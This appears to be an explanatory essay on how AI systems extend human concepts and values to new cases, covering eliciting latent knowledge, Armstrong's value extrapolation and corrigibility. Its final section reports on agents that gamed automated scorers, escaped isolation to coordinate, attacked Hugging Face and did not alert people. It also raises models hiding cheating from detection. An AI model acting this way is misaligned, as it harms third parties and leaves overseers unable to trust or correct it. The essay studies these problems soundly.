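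One way to know the right answer is to use a task that researchers can check and make only the training signal unreliable. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They showed a language model a one-digit addition and a user's answer, and the model had to say whether the answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for rejecting it and s points for accepting it, where s stood for how easily the evaluator could be swayed. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If all values in that range are equally common, a model without information about s earns 1 point on average whether it accepts or rejects a wrong answer, so the reward doesn't favor the accurate response.

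The method adds a description of the evaluator to each prompt, so that the model can learn how the rewarded answer depends on who is judging. Harris and colleagues then told the trained model that its evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, a level that never appeared in training. Its false-positive rate averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without descriptions and 47.6% for models trained with shuffled ones. Its accuracy rose from about 52% to 74%. The 21.6% average covers nine training runs, and the model learned the pattern in six of them.

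These results show that a model can sometimes extend a pattern to a better evaluator than any it was trained with. But the training signal was more informative than the one in the vault. The reward favoured the right answer whenever s was below 1, and the researchers could compute that answer themselves. In the vault, no evaluator's labels are right about undetectable tampering. Engineers could still describe an evaluator who is never fooled, but a model might take this to mean one who always knows the truth or one who always seems to know it, and the training examples would fit both readings.

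### Questions that nobody has settled

The question about the diamond has a true answer, however hard it is to find. Armstrong's AXRP example of temperature is different. The old concept has two successors, the physical quantity (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and the feeling of warmth, and they don't always match. They matched well enough in everyday experience that people had little reason to separate them. Hundreds of kilometres above the ground, the air can be hotter than 1,000 °C by the physical measure, but it is so thin that it wouldn't feel hot. Nothing that people said or thought before they knew this determines whether such air is "hot", because they had never meant one of the two rather than the other.

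Some old concepts have no clear descendant. Armstrong mentioned the ancient Greek elements, which included air and fire. Filan objected that he still uses both words every day and that people mostly agree on what they refer to. Armstrong replied by asking about the air on another planet. A concept's extension can therefore be settled for familiar cases but not for unfamiliar ones. Armstrong also pointed out that some predictions outlasted the theory, such as that a stone thrown into a pond will fall.

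People's loyalties can be unsettled in the same way. In slides for a talk, Armstrong gave the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist, and described such preferences as strong but underdefined. While Yugoslavia existed, one person could be loyal to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia without having to rank them. That became much harder after Croatia declared independence in 1991. Even a complete record of what this person did in the 1980s might not be enough to predict which loyalty they would put first, and they may not yet have had a ranking to predict.

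In 2026 Armstrong argued that people can test an empirical model against the world but have no such ground truth for values. A system that models the world can change or drop any concept that no longer helps. It might predict everything at the level of atoms and have no use for the concept "human". But an AI system that is supposed to protect humans can't drop that concept, even if it has stopped being useful for prediction, because something still has to play the role of "human" in its goals.

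Armstrong's contrast needs a qualification. Experiments can test theories, but they can't determine which of two good concepts a word should refer to. Physicists can confirm everything they believe about energy and entropy, and neuroscientists everything they believe about skin, without finding out whether thin air at 1,000 °C is "hot". A system that only makes predictions can use both concepts and drop the word. The choice matters once someone wants the system to act, for example to keep a room from getting too hot. The contrast is therefore between using a concept to predict and using it to choose, and values are concepts that people always use to choose.

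Success is also hard to define without a ground truth. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong acknowledged that judging whether a concept has extrapolated *well* depends on human values, which would also have to be extrapolated. He denied that there is a "true essence of human value" to discover. As evidence that extrapolation can still go well, he cited the phrase "all men are created equal". Its writers did not intend to give women the vote, but he sees a fairly straight line from their words to the suffragettes.

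He also thinks people constructed legal equality from a jumble of feelings about fairness. If they threw it away and started again from those feelings, they might end up with a different concept. So an AI system that learned only from those feelings might arrive at a good extension that isn't the one people now hold. In 2026 Armstrong suggested testing whether an AI system extends human values at least as well as any human would. This gives a usable standard when people extend a value in similar ways, but not when they disagree.

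The same difficulty arises when scientists want to combine databases. They need an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary that fixes what kinds of things exist in their subject and how they are related. Neuhaus and Hastings argue in *The illusory goal of automating ontology development* that building one takes more than writing down what experts already think. The experts often disagree, so the builders have to negotiate a consensus. Existing AI approaches can't do the whole job, because part of what the ontology should contain doesn't exist until the experts have agreed on it.

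### From one safe answer to every answer

Flint, who defended ordinary learning with his example of cats and dogs, is also one of the people behind an argument that uncheckable and unsettled questions are harder to separate than they look. He and his co-authors ask what would follow if someone had an *automated ontology identifier*, a method that finds human concepts inside a predictor without human help. They assume the following:

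1. **Objective answers.** The question has a true answer, yes or no, in every case under consideration.
2. **An easy set.** There is a limited set of cases that people can recognise and in which they always answer correctly.
3. **Safety.** When the method trains a reporter on the easy set, that reporter never answers "yes" if the truth is "no". It may wrongly answer "no".
4. **Generalisation.** The reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.
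5. **No dead ends.** However large the easy set becomes, people can find a new predictor that allows the method to do this again, until no cases are left.

The safety assumption implies that the reporter's first "yes" outside the easy set is correct, so people can add that case to the easy set, train a new predictor and reporter, and repeat. They keep all the reporters and answer "yes" whenever any of them outputs "yes". This combination is also safe because none of the reporters ever outputs a wrong "yes". The last assumption implies that the process stops only when it has settled every case.

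Flint and his co-authors find this suspicious because some cases are so strange that people would have to adjust the concept, and how they adjust it depends on their purposes. They describe a paragliding event where the organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a valid licence. The organisers could reasonably have fitted this pilot into their scheme in more than one way, and they chose based on the distinction's purpose.

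A reporter that settled every case would have to make such choices the way people would, which requires information about what people value. But its labels answered only factual questions, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and its designers deliberately left out questions about values. It is therefore unclear where the reporter would get this information.

Flint and his co-authors conclude that probably no method can guarantee both safety and generalisation from a finite set of easy cases. They say they did not reach a formal impossibility result and that either half of the argument could be mistaken. They add that such a result would not affect ordinary machine learning.

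### What repetition can and cannot add

Several readers replied that repetition can't create information. The reporter's new labels are calculated from the original data, so a learner that had already drawn every conclusion from that data would learn nothing from them. In Bayesian terms, if D is the original data and D′ is something the learner computed from D, then

P(H | D, D′) = P(H | D)

for any hypothesis H about what people mean.

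This is correct, and it has a consequence for the safety assumption. Let V be the set of candidate extensions that the learner has not ruled out, and suppose that it contains the intended one. To be certain of never saying "yes" wrongly, the reporter can say "yes" only for cases in K, the set of cases that every candidate in V includes. If people add the cases in K to the labels as "yes", every candidate in V still fits, so V and K stay the same. An ideal reporter therefore makes no further progress after the first round.

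Flint accepted that no scheme can do better than an ideal Bayesian learner. He replied that the open question is how much the original data contains, since repetition might just be a slow way of working out what is already there. When someone solves a sudoku, each number they fill in follows from the printed clues and adds no information, but it helps them find the next one. Real reporters may likewise need many rounds to find all of K.

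The reply therefore doesn't show that a safe reporter can't settle many new cases. It does show that the information about values would come from the choice of V. The four candidate rules for the captioned faces agree on *happy* only for a smiling face captioned "HAPPY", so a perfectly safe reporter that treated all four as possible could never answer *happy* for a mismatched photograph. If it had already ruled out the caption rule and the rule that requires both features, the remaining two would agree that a smiling face captioned "SAD" is *happy*. The reporter could then settle one new case, using knowledge from whatever ruled out the other two rules.

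New predictors can also bring in new evidence, since Flint and his co-authors allow people to collect more kinds of sensor data in each round. This evidence about the world can show that a robber swapped the diamond, but not how people would want to extend the word "diamond".

The step from one new case to every case has two further gaps. The first is that a reporter can keep settling new cases forever and still leave many unsettled. Flint and his co-authors use the example of deciding whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology. A reader supposed that people can label simple essays of up to 100,000 characters, and proposed a reporter that deletes a space from the end of a slightly longer essay and classifies the rest. Each round extends the reporter to essays one character longer, but only if the extra characters are all spaces. It never classifies an essay with 100,001 characters and no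 space at the end. Flint suggested requiring the reporter to settle a fixed share of the remaining cases each round instead. If it settled half of them each time, ten rounds would leave less than 0.1%, but this requires a far stronger assumption than that it can settle one new case.

The other gap is that the safety assumption has to hold exactly. If each round's new label is 99% likely to be correct, and errors are independent, the chance of no mistakes in 100 rounds is about 37%. Flint proposed training several reporters and accepting a "yes" only when they all agree. Three reporters with independent 1% error rates would all be wrong about one time in a million. But reporters trained on the same labels may well share their mistakes, just as separately trained networks tend to learn the same shortcut. Three human simulators, for example, would all report the same fake diamond as real.

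### The mirrored dog and the mirrored diamond

If a safe reporter has to stop somewhere, Flint argues, choosing where also requires knowledge of human values. In his example, a robot surgeon plans to turn a pet dog's whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Each organ would work perfectly. But many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the mirrored dog would starve because it could not digest any food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of this would call the dog healthy after the operation and be baffled when it died a few days later, since even an autopsy would show normal organs.

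If something turned the diamond into its mirror image, the diamond would still be in the vault and nobody would mind. Flint asks how a reporter could learn that reflection matters for the dog but not for the diamond, and that moving or rotating matters for neither, unless it knew what people value about each. Engineers could tell the reporter to refuse all questions about mirror images, but someone would still have to anticipate the next strange change.

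Much of the difference is biological. A predictor that modeled dogs well would predict that this one will starve, and a reporter could pass that on without any information about what people value. An owner who knows nothing about mirrored molecules can't check whether the dog is healthy, but the question is still settled, because the owner would give a definite answer after learning the facts.

Knowledge of biology is not enough to decide which facts to report, however. The mirrored dog can't digest ordinary food, and its heart is on the other side of its chest. If every healthy dog in the training data could digest ordinary food and had its heart on the usual side, the two features always appeared together, and the labels don't show which of them "healthy" depends on. The reporter needs some information about what matters to dog owners in order to report the starvation and ignore the position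 of the heart.

It needs less information than Flint suggests, though. A reporter can detect that it should stop without identifying which candidate extension people want, as long as its candidates include the ones people might want. The table shows two plausible candidates for each concept.

| Change | Dog: its organs work | Dog: it can go on living normally | Diamond: the stone is in the vault | Diamond: its owner could sell it |
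|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved or turned | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mirror-imaged | yes | no | yes | yes |

The candidates for "healthy" give different answers about the mirrored dog, so the reporter should stop and ask, but the candidates for the diamond give the same answer in every row, so it can carry on. This doesn't require anyone to label a mirror image or forbid reflections, though it does require a second candidate for "healthy". A reporter that considered only whether the organs work would confidently approve the operation. Flint is right that a finite set of factual labels doesn't contain the knowledge needed to supply that candidate, but it is much easier to learn what people might plausibly mean than what they will finally decide. A model trained on a lot of text about pets would very likely know what people might mean by "healthy".

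### Allowing "ambiguous" as an answer

The argument about repeated labelling assumes that the question has a true answer in every case under consideration. Another reply is that human concepts may be *partial*, giving a definite answer in some cases and none in others. If someone grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust in the vault, there may be no fact about whether "the diamond" is there. A reporter that can answer "ambiguous" doesn't need the information about values that would settle such a case.

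This reply defeats the claim that a safe reporter would end up knowing human values. Flint and his co-authors restrict their argument to cases with objective answers, but the puzzle about values comes from cases in which people would have to revise the concept. One reader pointed out that these cases should have been excluded at the start. If they have no true answer, a reporter can settle every case that does have one and still know nothing about how people would revise the concept. If the set of cases does include them, the assumption that there are no dead ends already presupposes the information that Flint finds mysterious, so it is unsurprising that the reporter ends up with it.

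A partial concept can still guide action. A system that looks for a plan under which the diamond is definitely safe can choose one that never grinds it to dust, without having to classify the dust. It must still recognise ambiguous cases, which it can do by checking whether plausible extensions of the concept classify them differently. If it leaves out an extension that people would take seriously, it will treat some ambiguous cases as clear.

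Readers also objected that an unambiguous question can have an answer that people cannot check. If a thief has taken the diamond and a screen shows a picture of it, everyone who knew this would say the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues restrict their problem to such questions, which they call *narrow* ELK, and a commenter on Flint's argument thought these were the main cases to worry about. This reply also succeeds, because a reporter could answer such questions correctly without any view on how people should revise their concepts. But it shows only that a good reporter is possible. The human simulator and the direct translator still give the same answers about every scene that people can check, so the reply does not help in getting the translator rather than the simulator.

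An ambiguous question often has a closely related one that is unambiguous. Christiano and colleagues imagine that someone replaces a chair, one tiny piece at a time, between 7:05 and 7:06. People may disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but it is plainly false that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. An owner worried about tampering can therefore ask *why* the chair looks the same, without deciding what makes a chair the same chair.

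Christiano and colleagues treat a concept that rests on a mistaken theory in a similar way. Suppose people believe that flu comes from *miasma*, or bad air, while the AI system knows about viruses. In their view, if ten people catch flu at a party, the system should say that miasma was present, since something real was producing the pattern that people use the word for. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the system should say that it wasn't miasma. They add that the boundaries are fuzzy and that deciding what the system should do is a problem for philosophers rather than for machine learning.

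An AI system's answer of "ambiguous" is most useful when people can avoid the case or wait. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong said that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and everything else is mostly clear, and that some of the biggest fights have been over embryos and fetuses, where the line is unclear. He imagined how much harder it would be to extend those rights if Neanderthals were still alive in large numbers. One option he mentioned was to avoid creating new borderline cases such as these. That would work for an animal nobody has bred yet, but embryos already exist, and a hospital that asks an AI system for advice about one must act even if the system answers "ambiguous".

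## The assumptions on which alignment plans depend

An AI system that acts for people has to apply concepts like "harm" and "consent" to cases its developers never labelled, sometimes before anyone has settled what those concepts cover. Alignment plans differ in where the missing information is supposed to come from. The table lists four kinds of plan, which developers can combine.

| Plan | Where the missing information comes from | What the plan assumes |
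|---|---|---|
| Trust the prior | Pretraining, examples of good conduct, written principles | The extension the model favours is usually the one people want |
| Ask people | People's answers when candidate extensions diverge | The system notices the divergence in time, and people can answer |
| Keep several candidates | The system tries to act well without choosing one | Some worthwhile action is acceptable under every plausible candidate |
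| Build extrapolation in | A procedure for extending concepts, modelled on how people do it | Such a procedure exists, and developers can make it part of the system's goals |

Plans that try to avoid human values still have to extend some concept. Armstrong and Gorman discuss *attainable utility preservation*, a method for limiting an AI system's power and side effects by discouraging changes in how well it could achieve various goals. This measure tracks power well in typical situations, but they argue that in more general ones a system could satisfy it without being any less powerful. They make a similar point about a system whose reward depends on gas detectors around the world. The detectors' readings match what is in the air until the system learns to alter them.

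### Trusting the prior

Developers who train a model on examples of good conduct, or on written principles, rely on it to extend both to new cases as the developers would. A principle can settle a specific ambiguity, as "go by the face" does for the captioned photographs. But the model also has to extend the concepts in the principle itself. "Do not deceive people" leaves open whether a report that omits something important can be deceptive when every sentence in it is true. A clarification would help, but it would add more concepts for the model to extend.

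How much the developers need to write down therefore depends on the prior. Armstrong's example is Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*, who has to throw a ring into the fires of Mount Doom. Nobody needs to tell him not to rename his house "Mount Doom" and use the fireplace. Armstrong expects that a system could also work from a short list of principles if it extended values as well as people do.

A reader of Armstrong's 2026 posts thinks pretraining already provides most of this. On this view, a model trained on human writing copies human psychology, so its values extend about as far as people's do, and it becomes uncertain where people would. The reader expects it to copy human faults too, such as behaving worse when nobody is watching, and warns that later training could spoil what it has learned. Wentworth's "alignment by default" also relies on what a model learns before anyone teaches it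 values, though he thought the approach would probably fail.

### Asking people when the candidates diverge

A system can ask people which extension is right instead of favouring the right one itself, but it has to ask in a way they can understand. DivDis and ACE can do this by showing someone a photograph. Armstrong argues that for larger decisions, even the idea of an informed and uncoerced answer needs extending to new cases. A list of every atom's future position would be accurate but useless to a person, so the system has to summarise, and it needs information about what people care about to decide what to leave out. For instance, it might have to choose whether to mention the suffering of insects.

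"Uncoerced" is no easier to define. "Do this or your child dies, and there is no time to explain" puts enormous pressure on a parent, but a parent would want to hear it if it were true. They would not want the system to have created the danger, or to have let it develop to get a particular answer. This objection hardly affects a face classifier, whose owner can answer at a glance, but it matters more when people know about a situation only through the system's description.

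People also need to be able to correct the system after a bad answer. Researchers call a system that cooperates with correction *corrigible*, and Armstrong told Filan that corrigibility is itself an extension of a familiar concept, the well-intentioned assistant. A narrower substitute is to make a system indifferent to whether people switch it off. Armstrong points out that such a system wouldn't resist being switched off, but it might still destroy the off-button, for example by melting it down to make a commemorative coin.

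### Acting where the candidates agree, or compromising between them

A cautious system could keep all the plausible candidates and take only actions that are acceptable under every one. Keeping more candidates makes it more likely that the intended extension is among them, but leaves the system able to do less. If a useful action has a 95% chance of being acceptable under each candidate, independently of the others, it will be acceptable under all of them about 60% of the time with ten candidates and only 0.6% of the time with a hundred.

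With *conservative combination*, Armstrong looks for a compromise instead. In the interview with Filan, he said that people can combine different preferences because most things matter less to them the more of them they already have. Most people haven't decided how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but few of the answers they might give would lead to a world without art or without people.

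He suggested adding the logarithms of the candidates' values. Suppose a system divides a budget between liberty and the relief of pain, because it has two candidate accounts of a good life and each values only one of these. If a share x goes to liberty, adding the values gives x + (1 − x), which is 1 for every split. The slightest difference in efficiency would then justify spending the whole budget on one of them. Adding logarithms gives

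log x + log(1 − x)

which is highest at x = ½ and falls without limit as either share approaches zero. If the system gives the liberty account a probability of p and weights the logarithms accordingly, the best share for liberty is p. An account with a probability of 1% would still get 1% of the budget.

Using logarithms doesn't answer Filan's objection about the bank balance, where one candidate assigns more value to a high balance and the other, once the blockchain is long enough, assigns more value to a low one. If the two values are b and 1 − b, where b is the balance as a share of the highest possible, the sum of their logarithms is highest when the account is half full, which is not the best balance under either candidate. If the values are b and −b, the second is negative and has no logarithm.

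Armstrong conceded the point for strictly opposed values, but most candidates are not strictly opposed. He said a candidate that values human flourishing combines easily with one that values paperclips, because there can be more of both, but is very difficult to combine with one that values extreme suffering. He ignored reversals like the one in the bank balance because he expected a real one to leave traces in what a person says and does, such as talk of cashing out on a certain date.

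This reply removes the reversed candidate before the compromise begins, so the plan still depends on a prior. It requires less of the prior than a plan that trusts it completely, because the prior only has to exclude implausible reversals, not rank the intended extension first. But sometimes both opposed candidates are plausible, as with the face rule and the caption rule. A classifier that labels photographs *happy* or *sad* can't compromise between those rules when a photograph's face and caption don't match, so it can only choose one, decline to answer or ask.

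### Building extrapolation in

In 2026 Armstrong divided approaches to extending concepts into three classes:

- **Naive generalisation** applies a system's current categories to new cases unchanged. A classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow behind the wolves will keep looking for snow.
- **Guided generalisation** relies on people to oversee the system and keep correcting it, so the ability to extend concepts well comes from them.
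- **Explicit generalisation** gives the system its own robust ability to extend concepts, as people do. Human oversight still helps, but the system does not depend on it.

He proposes to develop the explicit kind in stages. A system would first learn to recognise when a situation is new in a way that could matter for values, then to work out which concepts are relevant, and finally to reach a verdict and review it. He thinks partial success would also be useful, because a system that mastered only the first stage could stop, and one that also mastered the second could ask a well-chosen question.

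Armstrong doubts that guided generalisation is enough. It supplies judgements that the system failed to reach by itself. Enough of these might eventually teach the system to extend values correctly, but it might first learn to fake doing so. He also doubts that larger models will be enough, because a model could work out what people would want and still pursue something else. He argues that developers who had an explicit procedure for extending values could make it part of the system's goals from the start.

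Such a procedure would be a prior that developers had designed, so the argument about labels doesn't count against it, but that argument doesn't show that anyone can build it either. Armstrong describes early results as promising, though he has not set out the full research agenda and was looking for funding, possibly as a company. He acknowledges that treating these problems as one is a judgement call, and that the way to find out whether it is right is to try it.

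One commenter questioned whether a separate ability is missing, since human brains are also neural networks and learn from much richer experience than text. Armstrong replied that part of this ability is unconscious and has a structure that existing models lack. He bases this partly on research into how experts make sense of unfamiliar situations.

He emphasises that the proposal also carries a risk. A system that can extend "happiness" to new circumstances has to learn which features of the world can occur without each other, and that knowledge would make it more capable in general. He expects general capability to do little to improve concept extension, because a system that only makes predictions can drop a concept that stops being useful. He therefore wants researchers to develop the ability early, while AI systems are weaker and easier to control.

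### Where each plan could fail

The disagreement over these plans comes down to a few questions that people could answer by observation, at least in part.

| Question | What would help answer it | Plans that fail if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the intended extension among the candidates found? | Whether any candidate matches people's answers on new cross-type examples | All four |
| Does the prior rank it first? | How often the system's unaided answers match what its owners want | Trusting the prior |
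| Does the system notice the divergence before acting? | How often it stops for cross-type examples, and how often it stops needlessly | Asking people; building extrapolation in |
| Can people answer the query? | Whether their answers survive new information and different wording | Asking people |
| Is one wrong choice cheap enough to bear? | The size of the loss, how far it spreads and whether people can reverse it | Trusting the prior, and any plan that learns from its mistakes |
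| Does the system pursue the concept, rather than merely represent it? | What it does when another course would earn it more | All four |

Researchers can already check the list of candidates when they have built the features themselves. In the test with four small pictures, DivDis found an excellent classifier for one picture and nothing much better than chance for another. Nobody has a complete list of plausible extensions for human values, but developers could test a model on a concept that has already been extended. They could train it only on text from before surgeons learned to restart a heart, ask how people might extend the word "dead", and check whether its suggestions include the definition doctors later adopted. A model trained on later medical texts could repeat that definition without working out the extension. Armstrong similarly warns that a model trained on enough examples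 of both wolves and huskies can classify them correctly without extending any concept.

The evidence about the ranking differs from task to task. Small networks trained from scratch classified by digit rather than by vehicle, while pretrained language models classified reviews by sentiment, as most people probably would. Emergent misalignment shows that a pretrained model can also favour an extension its developers would reject. An average over many tasks would hide these differences. Someone who plans to rely on a model's prior for "harm" needs to know how the model extends "harm", and good results on film reviews are little evidence of that.

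Noticing that candidates diverge is difficult partly because nearly every situation is new in some respect. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 involve a divergence that matters. If it stops to ask about 90% of these and 5% of the others, it asks 585 questions, of which only 90 are useful. People who receive 495 needless questions may stop reading them carefully, and the system still misses ten cases that mattered. The evidence so far is discouraging. The networks in the digit-and-vehicle tests stayed confident when the vehicle contradicted the digit, and the language models in *QuestBench* had trouble recognising that a problem was incomplete. A system that keeps several candidates can check whether they disagree, but this helps only if it has kept the right ones.

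People can easily say which rule they want for captioned faces, but the work on eliciting latent knowledge concerns cases in which they would confidently give the wrong answer. Developers could test for this by asking people about a case, telling them more about it and asking again. If people often changed their answers, that would show the first ones were unreliable. If they rarely did, that would be weaker evidence that the first answers were right, because everyone might still lack the same crucial fact.

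The harm a wrong choice would do determines how good the other answers need to be. If a system's preferred extension is right 95% of the time, and people always answer correctly, asking them is worthwhile when a mistake does more than 20 times as much harm as a question. At 99.9%, the mistake has to do more than 1,000 times as much harm. This calculation works for holiday photographs, where the owner can correct the label later. It is less useful when a mistake is irreversible, or when many copies of a model share the same prior and all make the mistake at once.

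The last question in the table is about motivation. A system might have the intended extension among its concepts, rank it first when someone asks what people want, and still act on another candidate. Asking it to explain the concept can't reveal this, because the explanation would be the same either way. The informative cases are those where the system could gain something by ignoring what it knows people want.

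### Agents that score well without doing the task as meant

AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, provided such cases in 2026. When an automated scorer accepts only proper solutions, "scores well" and "does the task as meant" are fully correlated. They diverge when the scorer has a flaw or the task has no proper solution.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often tried to cheat by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. METR detected this more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted these attempts.

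| How METR counts the attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The top row uses "completes the task as meant" and the bottom row uses "scores well", and the results differ by a factor of at least 24. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It also notes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, and that its tests focused on the model's capabilities rather than its alignment.

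*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a more serious case. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks that each allowed only one specified approach. By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to complete that way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score. Most of them were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

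The agents often wrote in their reasoning that their actions were outside the task. In a few cases this changed what they did. One agent refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulative. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely limited what the agents did. Many agents could therefore identify the intended extension of the task and notice that they were departing from it, yet still act on something else.

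The incident also exposes a weakness in plans that rely on a system to ask when it notices a divergence, because the system needs both a way to ask and a reason to do so. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone.

These findings have limits. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although copies of the model had taken part in the attack. They also caught the model making errors. They checked only 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether agents understood that their behaviour was unintended. An agent's written reasoning may also not fully explain why it acted.

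Neither report shows which cause was at work. At least three explanations fit the behaviour, and they call for different evidence.

| Possible cause | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded only proper solutions, but the models' prior favoured "scores well" | Training records in which cheating never earned a reward |
| Training sometimes rewarded cheating | Training records in which it did |
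| The agents usually pursued the task as meant, but impossible tasks or messages from other agents changed what they did | Much less cheating when the same agents work alone on solvable tasks |

If training had rewarded only proper solutions, the rewards would have fitted both goals, as the labels do for the captioned faces. Developers would then need a better prior or some cross-type examples. If training had rewarded cheating, the rewards would have favoured the wrong goal, as mistaken ratings can. More training of the same kind would then make the problem worse.

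Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. They mention that, according to one researcher, developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed one another's requests. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether the misbehaviour stems from reinforcement learning.

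Later models may be harder to judge. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to detect and report it. METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could mean that a model does tasks as people intend, or that it still pursues the score and hides this better.
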